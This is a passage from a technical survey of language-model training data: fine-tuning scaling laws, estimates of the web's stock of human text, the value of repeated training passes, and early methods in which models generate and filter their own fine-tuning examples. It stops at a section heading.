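Scores on the training tasks peaked when there were around 200 of them and fell as more were added. Larger models peaked later and declined less. Small models apparently lack the capacity to learn hundreds of tasks without getting worse at some, so a model needs enough parameters to benefit from very varied examples.

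Good examples could still make up for a large difference in size. The 3-billion-parameter Flan model scored 50.3% on MMLU, while OPT-IML, a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 2,000 tasks, scored 49.1%. The two models also had different pretraining, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole result. In a cleaner comparison, the same 3-billion-parameter model scored only 35.6% when trained on Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of about 1,600 tasks, instead of the Flan examples. Reversing some of the Flan examples, so that the model had to write the question for a given answer, added almost nine points.

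### A thousand chosen examples

In Meta's *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the preference for quality over quantity much further by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection. The examples covered many subjects but had a uniform style. They totaled about 750,000 tokens, so by the 6ND rule ten passes through them took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

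Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples generated by another model.

Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model suggested why so few examples were enough. Training on up to 16 times as many forum answers did not improve the model's responses, as rated by ChatGPT, but filtering the same kind of answers for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA itself was trained on 1,000 examples that included no dialogues, and it failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. A version trained with 30 added dialogues failed in one of 46, and the share of excellent replies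 rose from 45% to 76%.

Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" to explain these results. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, parameter count and pretraining text are the main limits on performance, and fine-tuning examples are scarce only because good ones are laborious to write. That labour was one reason for developers to have models write the examples.

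However, the test was narrow. Most prompts asked for advice, explanations or creative writing, which a knowledgeable and polite model handles well. Even on these prompts, GPT-4 won more often than it lost.

### What a doubling buys

Google's researchers studied tasks with a clearer standard. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters to translate from English into German or Chinese and to summarise news articles. The largest data set had 25 million examples. Their results fitted a multiplicative law:

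L = E + A/(N^a × F^b).

F is now the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss that remains however large N and F become. Doubling the examples divides the part of the loss above E by 2^b, and doubling the parameters divides it by 2^a. For English-to-German translation, the fitted exponents are a = 0.52 and b = 0.15. With a billion parameters and a million examples, the law predicts a loss of 0.75 + 0.32 = 1.07, where 0.75 is E. Doubling the examples lowers the loss to 1.03, and doubling the parameters instead lowers it to 0.97.

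The same calculation for each task gives the following reductions in the part of the loss above E.

| Task | Doubling the examples | Doubling the parameters | Doubling the pretraining text | Extra examples that match doubled parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 10% | 30% | 14% | 11 times as many |
| English to Chinese | 9% | 21% | 11% | 5 times as many |
| Summarisation | 6% | 15% | 7% | 7 times as many |

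In every row of the table, doubling the parameters helps more than doubling the fine-tuning examples, but the table leaves out what each doubling costs. A developer with 5,000 examples can double them by paying for another 5,000. Doubling the parameters means pretraining a new model, or using a larger one that somebody else has released and paying about twice as much to run it. The balance is very different for a developer with five million examples, who would have to pay for another five million.

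The finding that increasing model size helps more than adding pretraining text also has a simple explanation. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of text only for their billion-parameter models, which had been trained on at least 84 tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla ratio. At that ratio, a model has too few parameters for the amount of text, and the Chinchilla formula would also predict more benefit from adding parameters than from adding text. The result is therefore weak evidence about models trained at a lower ratio.

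The multiplicative law implies that a sufficiently large model can compensate for any shortage of examples, whereas in the Chinchilla formula extra parameters cannot remove the loss due to limited data. This agrees with what Hernandez and colleagues saw in pretrained models, but the evidence for it is limited. On models and data sets left out of the fit, the multiplicative law predicted English-to-German losses somewhat better than an additive one, with an average error of 0.0048 against 0.0079 when model size varied. For summarisation, the additive law was slightly more accurate. Some predictions for the 16-billion-parameter models were quite inaccurate.

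Extra examples help less with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. With LoRA, doubling the examples removes only about 2% to 5% of the loss above E. Zhang and colleagues recommend methods like LoRA for a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning for millions.

### Bringing out an ability and adding one

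LIMA's ratings stopped improving with more examples, while the losses of Google's translation models kept falling. Both results can be right, because a few examples can bring out an ability that a model already has, but adding a new ability takes many. LIMA started from a 65-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data already included a great deal of advice and explanation, so fine-tuning only had to teach it to answer in that style. Google's models were much smaller, and their pretraining mixed English text with German or Chinese text but did not pair sentences with their translations, so fine-tuning had to teach much of the skill of translation.

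The teams also measured different things. Zhang's law predicts loss, which is affected by every departure from the reference translation. Zhou and colleagues found that as they trained LIMA for longer, its loss on unseen forum answers got worse while its own answers got better. A model's loss could therefore keep falling after people stopped noticing any improvement, or rise while they still noticed it.

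In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers, it preferred the LIMA version's 84% of the time and the mathematics version's less than 1% of the time. The case for LIMA rests on preference ratings like these, which can fail to reflect a large difference in ability.

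The team at Scale AI then sorted the models' mistakes. Formatting errors nearly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full 7,500. Across mathematics, coding and other tasks, accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples, and larger models gained more from the same data. Scale AI had helped OpenAI find contractors for InstructGPT and has an interest in showing that human examples are valuable. The scores are objective, but they don't show whether the models learned to reason better or only to use an existing ability more reliably.

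A change to the fine-tuning law makes room for what a model already knows. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples. Progress was slow at first and then settled into the usual power law. They fitted

L = E + B/(P + F^b),

where P, the "pre-learned data size", stands for what pretraining has already taught the model about the task. While F^b is much smaller than P, extra examples barely change the sum. If P were 100 and b were 0.5, going from 100 to 200 examples would remove under 4% of the loss above E. Going from one million to two million would remove 27%. An experiment that stopped at a few thousand examples could easily mistake the slow start for a plateau.

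The rectified law fitted the data with about a fifth of the older form's error. Lin and colleagues also found that parameter count is a poor basis for choosing among models from different developers. Such models differ so much in pretraining data and design that the larger of two may well be the worse one to fine-tune.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposes using small experiments to estimate a "transfer gap", which could help developers decide whether to spend money on pretraining or on fine-tuning data. The gap determines how efficiently a model would learn from fine-tuning examples if it had unlimited pretraining data. When the gap is large, more pretraining cannot replace examples of the task, so fine-tuning data is a likely bottleneck. The study varied the number of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples, but not model size.

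### How much a model still needs to be taught

*LIMO* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 817 chosen examples with detailed reasoning brought a model to 57.1% on AIME, a hard competition for American school students, and to 94.8% on an easier collection of competition problems. Earlier models did worse after fine-tuning on a hundred times as many examples. The proposed explanation is that newer models learn so much mathematics in pretraining that a few hundred examples can show them how to use it. As pretraining improves, fine-tuning can therefore bring out abilities, such as mathematics, that it once seemed to have to add.

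Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced that boundary with a scale. They asked how short a computer program can be and still reach a given score on a task when it has access to a model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters, and its length in bits measures how much information the model still lacked. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the team searched for short ones, and their figures are upper limits on the minimum length.

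The pretrained models in the study solved less than 30% of the GSM8K problems without help. For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much, and even the largest programs did not do substantially better. This reconciles LIMA with Raghavendra's results fairly well, because a tiny amount of information produces most of the improvement, while gaining the last few points requires far more.

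The experiment also separates the effects of the training stages. With randomly set parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1%. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 600 kilobytes. After the later stages of training, programs larger than about one kilobyte made little difference. Part of that last improvement may come from practice on GSM8K's own training problems, which the later stages included.

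Other recent work suggests that many developers have more examples than they need. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with 7 and 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on worked reasoning scored higher when they saw fewer examples more often, for the same number of training updates. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) tests whether models can extract what texts share and where they disagree. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a quarter of the available examples was competitive with a 35-billion-parameter model, and adding the remaining examples improved its performance little.

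Nobody has yet shown that the multiplicative law holds for the varied, open-ended work that large models do in 2026. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that loss fell steadily with model size in two families of models, as Zhang's law predicts, but tested too few sizes to fit its own law. The examples most worth buying have also become harder to write. A model can learn a general manner of responding from about a thousand examples, and it learns facts mainly in pretraining. The remaining need is for expert skills that are rare in public text, and developers now pay specialists to demonstrate these skills or to write tasks on which a model can practise.

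## 2022–2026: how much human text is left, and how far repetition stretches it

A few hundred examples can bring out an ability only if the model already learned it in pretraining, so the supply of pretraining text still matters. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter made that supply look small. From 2022, researchers tried to estimate how much text people have written and measured how much a model gains from training on the same text again.

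### Counting the public web

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) published the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* and revised it in 2024. They took Google's index as a measure of the public web and put it at about 250 billion pages. From Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, they calculated that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives

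250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

All three numbers are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A simulation that allowed for this uncertainty gave a median of 510 trillion tokens.

As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text people write. They used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, then scaled that amount by the number of internet users in each year and added up the years. The total is an upper limit because it includes social media posts and other text that search engines cannot reach.

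| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | not estimated |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | not estimated |

Villalobos and colleagues estimated from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of the web, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. Training on the same text several times makes up for some of the loss, and they counted this as multiplying the stock by up to five. A fifth of the web's 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. Multiplying that by three for repetition gives about 300 trillion, which is Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

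The 2022 version estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. It assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could outperform those trained on curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text raised it by a further factor of two to five. These revisions moved the forecast to 2028.

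### When demand reaches the supply

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. One assumes that the training sets of notable language models keep growing about 2.4-fold a year, as they had since 2010. The largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so four more years at that rate would bring them to 330 trillion. The other starts from the compute that developers will probably be able to afford and converts it into tokens with the 20-to-1 rule. Giving both equal weight, they found that a single training run would most likely use the full stock in 2028. Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032.

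With 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained once on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters. By the 6ND rule, training it would take

6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI's own figure of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the stock it projects for 2028.

Known training runs are well short of this. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining the largest models. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much compute corresponds to about 41 trillion tokens. The companies with the strongest models seldom disclose how much text they use, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, and NVIDIA reported 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026.

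Overtraining brings the limit much closer. For a fixed compute budget, raising the number of tokens per parameter fivefold multiplies the total number of tokens by about 2.2, the square root of five. Epoch AI calculated that fivefold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2027, and hundredfold overtraining by 2025. Mohri and colleagues take a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 220 trillion tokens. A developer with that much compute could therefore already be short of text if it wanted a small model that is cheap to run, but it would have plenty if it were willing to run a larger one.

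Paying people to write more would hardly help. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold far more text, perhaps a quadrillion tokens each, but demand grows so quickly that adding them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Training on this text would also seriously violate its writers' privacy.

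### Closed sites and machine-written pages

Many website owners have since tried to stop AI developers from crawling their sites. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the crawling rules of about 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. In a single year, new rules closed off about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. These restrictions mainly limit access to new text, since Common Crawl and the developers still have their old copies. A developer that can afford a licence may still get access.

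Machine-written text is also mixing with the human text that remains. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or between a tenth and a quarter of what they estimate people upload. Much of this output never reaches a public page, but the part that does is hard to separate from human writing. Mohri and colleagues used pages that Common Crawl had gathered before 2023, which probably include little machine-written text. They expect later collections to contain a larger share. Counting new web pages therefore overstates how much human text they add.

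### What another pass is worth

If new text is scarce, a developer can train on the old text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. With the same compute, four passes over a text gave almost the same loss as one pass over four times as much text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, set out the formula that Muennighoff's team used to convert repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

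D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))).

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The constant R* determines how slowly repeated text loses its value, and Muennighoff's team put it at about 15.4. For four passes, R is 3, so the text is worth

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7

times as much as in a single pass. D_eff then takes the place of D in the Chinchilla formula.

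| Passes | Equivalent new text, as a multiple of U | Value of the last pass compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 58% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| unlimited | 16.4 | 0% |

For the same model, forty passes over the text take ten times as much compute as four, but are worth only about four times as much text. This is why Villalobos and colleagues counted repetition as multiplying the stock by at most five, below the highest multiples the formula allows.

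### When more passes do harm

A model that trains on the same text too many times overfits, meaning that it memorises particular passages and its loss on unseen text rises. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. In Muennighoff's formula, however, another pass can never make a model worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

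Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes. They gave overfitting its own term in the formula. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U.

The third term counts every repeated token as new. The last term is the penalty for repetition, and P is a constant. The penalty rises with N because a model with more parameters can memorise more, and falls with U because a larger collection of text is harder to memorise. Each extra pass lowers the third term by less than the one before, while the penalty keeps growing, so the loss eventually starts to rise. In the most accurate version of the formula, each extra pass also raises the penalty by more than the one before.

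With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, Muennighoff's formula gives an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while Lovelace's gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger one reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one, and also did better on a set of 19 language tasks.

Muennighoff's team originally advised spending extra compute on more passes rather than on larger models. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the team's use of the Chinchilla constants, which came from DeepMind's runs and explained only 71% of the variation in the team's own single-pass runs. Constants fitted to the team's own runs explained 99%, and with those the older formula also implies spending extra compute on larger models.

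Chai and Xiong (2026) help explain why the best number of passes varies so much between studies. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, they compared models trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained once on new text. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The damage from further passes depended on the same ratio as in Lovelace's penalty:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = R × N/U.

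The loss here is in bits per byte, which does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. For a model with five distinct tokens per parameter, four passes over the data give z = 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.01, which is hardly noticeable. Forty passes give z = 7.8 and an extra loss of about 0.18.

For a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes falls as the model grows. On a billion distinct tokens, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4 on ordinary web pages and was lower on computer code, which is more predictable. Training on each piece of text several times in a row was far worse than going through the whole collection repeatedly.

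The number of examples in each training batch also affects how much repetition a model can take. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports a case in which repeating a billion tokens with a carefully chosen batch size worked as well as training on six to eight times as much distinct text. The benefit over the same baseline was smaller when the batch size was left unchanged.

 Choosing the batch size well was worth about as much as doubling the distinct text.

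Large models may get less out of repetition than these results suggest. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) kept Muennighoff's formula but let R* vary. In their fit, R* falls as model size or text per parameter increases. At 20 distinct tokens per parameter, it is about 5 for a model with 300 million parameters, 2 for one with 3 billion and 0.8 for one with 30 billion. By this formula, the 30-billion-parameter model could not gain more from unlimited passes over its text than from one pass over 1.8 times as much distinct text. Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-pass rule holds only for models with around 3 billion parameters.

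The largest model in Qin's study had 600 million parameters, so its figure for 30 billion parameters is an extrapolation by a factor of fifty. Chai and Xiong found the opposite of Qin's trend for text per parameter. In their experiments, repeated tokens kept more of their value when the model trained on more tokens per parameter. They argue that Qin's method, which works backwards from a fitted formula, turns small errors in the loss into large errors in the estimated value of a token. Their own measurements avoid that problem, but they trained without weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting. Their largest model had 2 billion parameters, so neither study settles how well repetition works for the largest models.

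*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit to repeated text faster than dense models do.

### Strict filters or more text

A developer can also stretch its supply of text by filtering less. Strict filters keep only a percent or two of Common Crawl, so a developer that uses them has to repeat the remaining text sooner. Even so, up to ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat one pass over an unfiltered collection ten times larger, according to a 2025 finding cited in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which argues for strict filtering of German text.

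Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage of filtering reverses with enough compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each version, for many passes where that helped. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. From about 330 million parameters up, models that trained for long enough reached their lowest loss on the unfiltered text.

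Larger models could even learn from damaged text. Adding pages with their words in random order eventually lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because shuffled pages still show which words tend to appear together, such as "France" and "Paris".

The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so part of its disadvantage may come from having so little text. The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text also rises steeply with the size of the collection. For a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues predict a requirement of about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. This is a very long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens.

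For now, a moderate filter is probably best. In the experiments of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, one pass over unfiltered text beat repeated passes over strictly filtered text, but a moderate filter would probably have beaten both. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that using Wikipedia text twice within a larger mixture raised the loss only slightly compared with using twice as much distinct Wikipedia text, while heavier repetition was much worse. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported gains from up to 12 passes over the synthetic data for its Phi-4 model, and suggests that carefully chosen text may tolerate more repetition than bulk web pages.

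These results mean that the amount of usable text depends partly on compute. Villalobos and colleagues counted 10% to 40% of the deduplicated web as usable. A developer with far more compute could use a larger share, although its model would learn less per token from the additional text.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach.

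Their standard recipe, which used more passes and larger models with the usual settings, stopped improving at a loss of 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept improving, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

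Ensembles lowered the loss further. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models trained separately from different random starts. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Distinct text the standard recipe would need to match it |
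|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the final row also extrapolates to infinitely many of them. Among the models Kim and colleagues trained, the best single model matched 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched 3.75 times as much.

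Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write text, and trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

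A single 300-million-parameter model could also generate training data for a new model of the same size, which then outperformed it. This is a clear, if small, example of useful self-generated data, because it required no stronger model and no additional human text. The improvement depended on mixing the generated data with the original text.

Later work supports using strong weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual setting cut their penalty for repetition by about 70%. It made models slightly worse when they saw each text only once, so it is worth using only when text is scarce. With 250 million distinct tokens, the stronger setting began to outperform the usual one at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

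Strong weight decay also weakens the case for diffusion language models. These models learn to fill in randomly hidden words, whereas ordinary language models predict the next token. Each pass hides different words, so a repeated passage gives the model something new to predict, and earlier studies found that diffusion models got more out of repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model, using 100 million distinct tokens and models with 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, which makes the two about equal, because the diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss. Most of the earlier advantage apparently came from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models that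 had too little protection against overfitting.

Hiding words during training can still help an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both from the original passage and from a copy with some words hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, even with strong weight decay. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, but it requires processing each passage twice.

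### The price in compute

Extra compute can therefore replace some text, but the amount required is large. By the 6ND rule, training Kim's ensemble of five models for 16 passes each takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A model with 20 training tokens per parameter, trained once on the same 200 million tokens, would have 10 million parameters and take 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 11,000 times less. At the same ratio, a 300-trillion-token run would go from 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 3 × 10³², about 600,000 times the estimate for the largest current runs. No developer could run Kim's full recipe on all the text of the web, though a few extra passes or a somewhat larger model would take far less compute.

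The evidence also comes from small experiments. Kim and colleagues found similar gains when they repeated their tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they used fitted curves to extrapolate those gains to larger amounts. NVIDIA used 20 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra, more than 12,000 times as many. Muennighoff's tests of moderate repetition used up to 900 billion training tokens, which is still far fewer than current pretraining runs use.

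The methods are more practical for specialised subjects, where a developer may have only a few billion good tokens and plenty of compute. Kim and colleagues tested them by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of the gain came from smaller batches, which the model trained on the full collection did not use. A single model improved from 30.6% to 35.8% with smaller batches and repeated passes over the same 4 billion tokens.

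## 2022–2024: models that generate and filter their own fine-tuning data

Kim and colleagues showed in 2025 that a small model could write useful pretraining text for another model of its own size. Researchers had been using models to write fine-tuning examples since 2022, because people take a long time to write good ones. Models write them quickly but get many wrong. Most procedures therefore use the same loop: a model writes many answers, a filter discards some, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. Filters range from checking answers against an answer key to using the model's own ratings of its answers.

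### Keeping the reasoning that reaches a known answer

Many collections of questions include the final answers but not the reasoning, which is the laborious part to write. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model fill in the reasoning. They used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and put about ten worked examples in its prompt. Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every training question.
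2. A program kept the reasoning wherever the answer matched the known one.
3. For each question that GPT-J got wrong, the team added the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and GPT-J wrote reasoning that led to it. The saved example left out the hint.
4. The team fine-tuned the original GPT-J on everything it had kept, and used the improved model for the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Fine-tuning on the answers without any reasoning brought it to 60.0%, and the model's own reasoning added the remaining 12.5 points. The result nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that had about 30 times as many parameters and was fine-tuned on the answers alone.

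On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. GPT-J solved so few of the training problems that it could learn from less than 29% of them, even with hints. An experiment with addition shows more clearly how one round can make the next possible. Without hints, the model generally had to become good at adding numbers of one length before it made progress on numbers one digit longer.

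In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind applied the loop to stronger models, from the PaLM 2 family, and to harder problems. Their version, ReST-EM, dropped the hints, which in early tests had led to more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning. Instead, the model wrote 32 solutions to each competition problem in the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each programming exercise in the APPS dataset. The team checked the solutions against an answer key and the programs with unit tests, then kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

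Singh and colleagues report that the largest model solved 41.9% of the MATH test problems after three rounds, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When the model wrote 64 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, accuracy rose from 44.0% before training to 48.8% after it. Gains on APPS were similar in size.

Singh and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with human ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, and another copy on one correct model-written solution to each of the same questions. The second copy scored higher, which suggests that human solutions aren't worth paying for when answers can be checked. A likely reason for the higher score is that the model's own solutions were closer to the way it already wrote, so fine-tuning had to change it less.

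### Voting in place of an answer key

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, filtered a model's solutions without using the known answers. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM generated 32 solutions to each of the 7,473 training questions in GSM8K. For each question, the team treated the most common final answer as correct and kept every solution that reached it. This works when correct solutions agree and wrong ones give many different answers. On GSM8K, answers reached by more solutions were more often correct.

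Fine-tuning raised single-solution accuracy from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost as high as the 74.4% that the original model had reached by voting over 32 solutions. The fine-tuned model thus achieved most of the benefit of voting with 1/32 of the inference compute. Voting with the new model raised accuracy further, to 82.1%. On five other sets of reading, science and logic questions, single-solution accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points.

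Generating the solutions took little compute. Each solution had at most 256 tokens, so PaLM generated at most 61 million tokens for GSM8K. At two operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

PaLM could also write most of the questions. Given ten real questions, it generated more, and the team kept those for which its multiple answers largely agreed. Fine-tuning on these raised single-solution accuracy to 66.2%. The gain was a little over half that from fine-tuning on the full set of real questions.

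UL2, a weaker public model, gained much less, improving from 5.4% to only 6.1% on GSM8K. Majority voting can also make a model worse. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time but makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, voting over enough samples will nearly always select the mistake, and fine-tuning then trains the model to make it every time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

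### Writing the tasks as well as the answers

An assistant has to handle all kinds of requests, and there are no existing question datasets for many of them. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 invent new tasks. They wrote the first 175 tasks themselves, each with one example. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the growing pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions. It then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction.

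For classification tasks, writing the input before the label gave lopsided data. When GPT-3 wrote sentences for a grammar-checking task, for example, nearly all of them were grammatical. The team therefore had it choose the label first and then write a matching input. A program discarded instructions that closely resembled existing ones, as well as obviously malformed examples. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

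This filter did not check whether answers were right. In a sample of 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a sensible task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and only 54% of the examples were sound in every part. Fine-tuning on these examples still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. On 252 new tasks closer to what users ask for, human raters judged the fine-tuned GPT-3's answers acceptable only five percentage points less often than those of the same InstructGPT model.

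Data with so many errors could help because the original GPT-3 mostly failed by writing irrelevant, repetitive text and not stopping. Examples with wrong answers still showed it what an answer looks like. As with LIMA, a limited number of examples was enough for this, and improvement nearly levelled off after 16,000 instructions. Correct answers still helped, and the fine-tuned model did about 10% better when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3's answers with those of a later InstructGPT model. This is distillation, which Alpaca and other imitation models soon relied on.

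### A model as its own judge

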